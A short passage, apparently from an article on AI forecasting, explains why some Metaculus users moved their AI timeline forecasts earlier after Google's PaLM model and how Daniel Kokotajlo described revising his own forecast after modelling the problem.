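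Some Metaculus users explained in comments why PaLM had changed their forecasts. In the comments Alexander collected, one user wrote that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another had already expected larger models to keep improving, but became more confident when PaLM confirmed it.

Kokotajlo gave a different account of his own forecast. He returned to the Metaculus question in April and May 2022 after about two years away. He said that his date had become earlier mostly because he had sat down and tried to model the problem, and that striking events often lead people to reopen a forecast even when the events are not the main evidence. Many other Metaculus users may have done the same. Most of the surveyed researchers had no forecast to reopen, since only about 45 of them had also answered in 2016.
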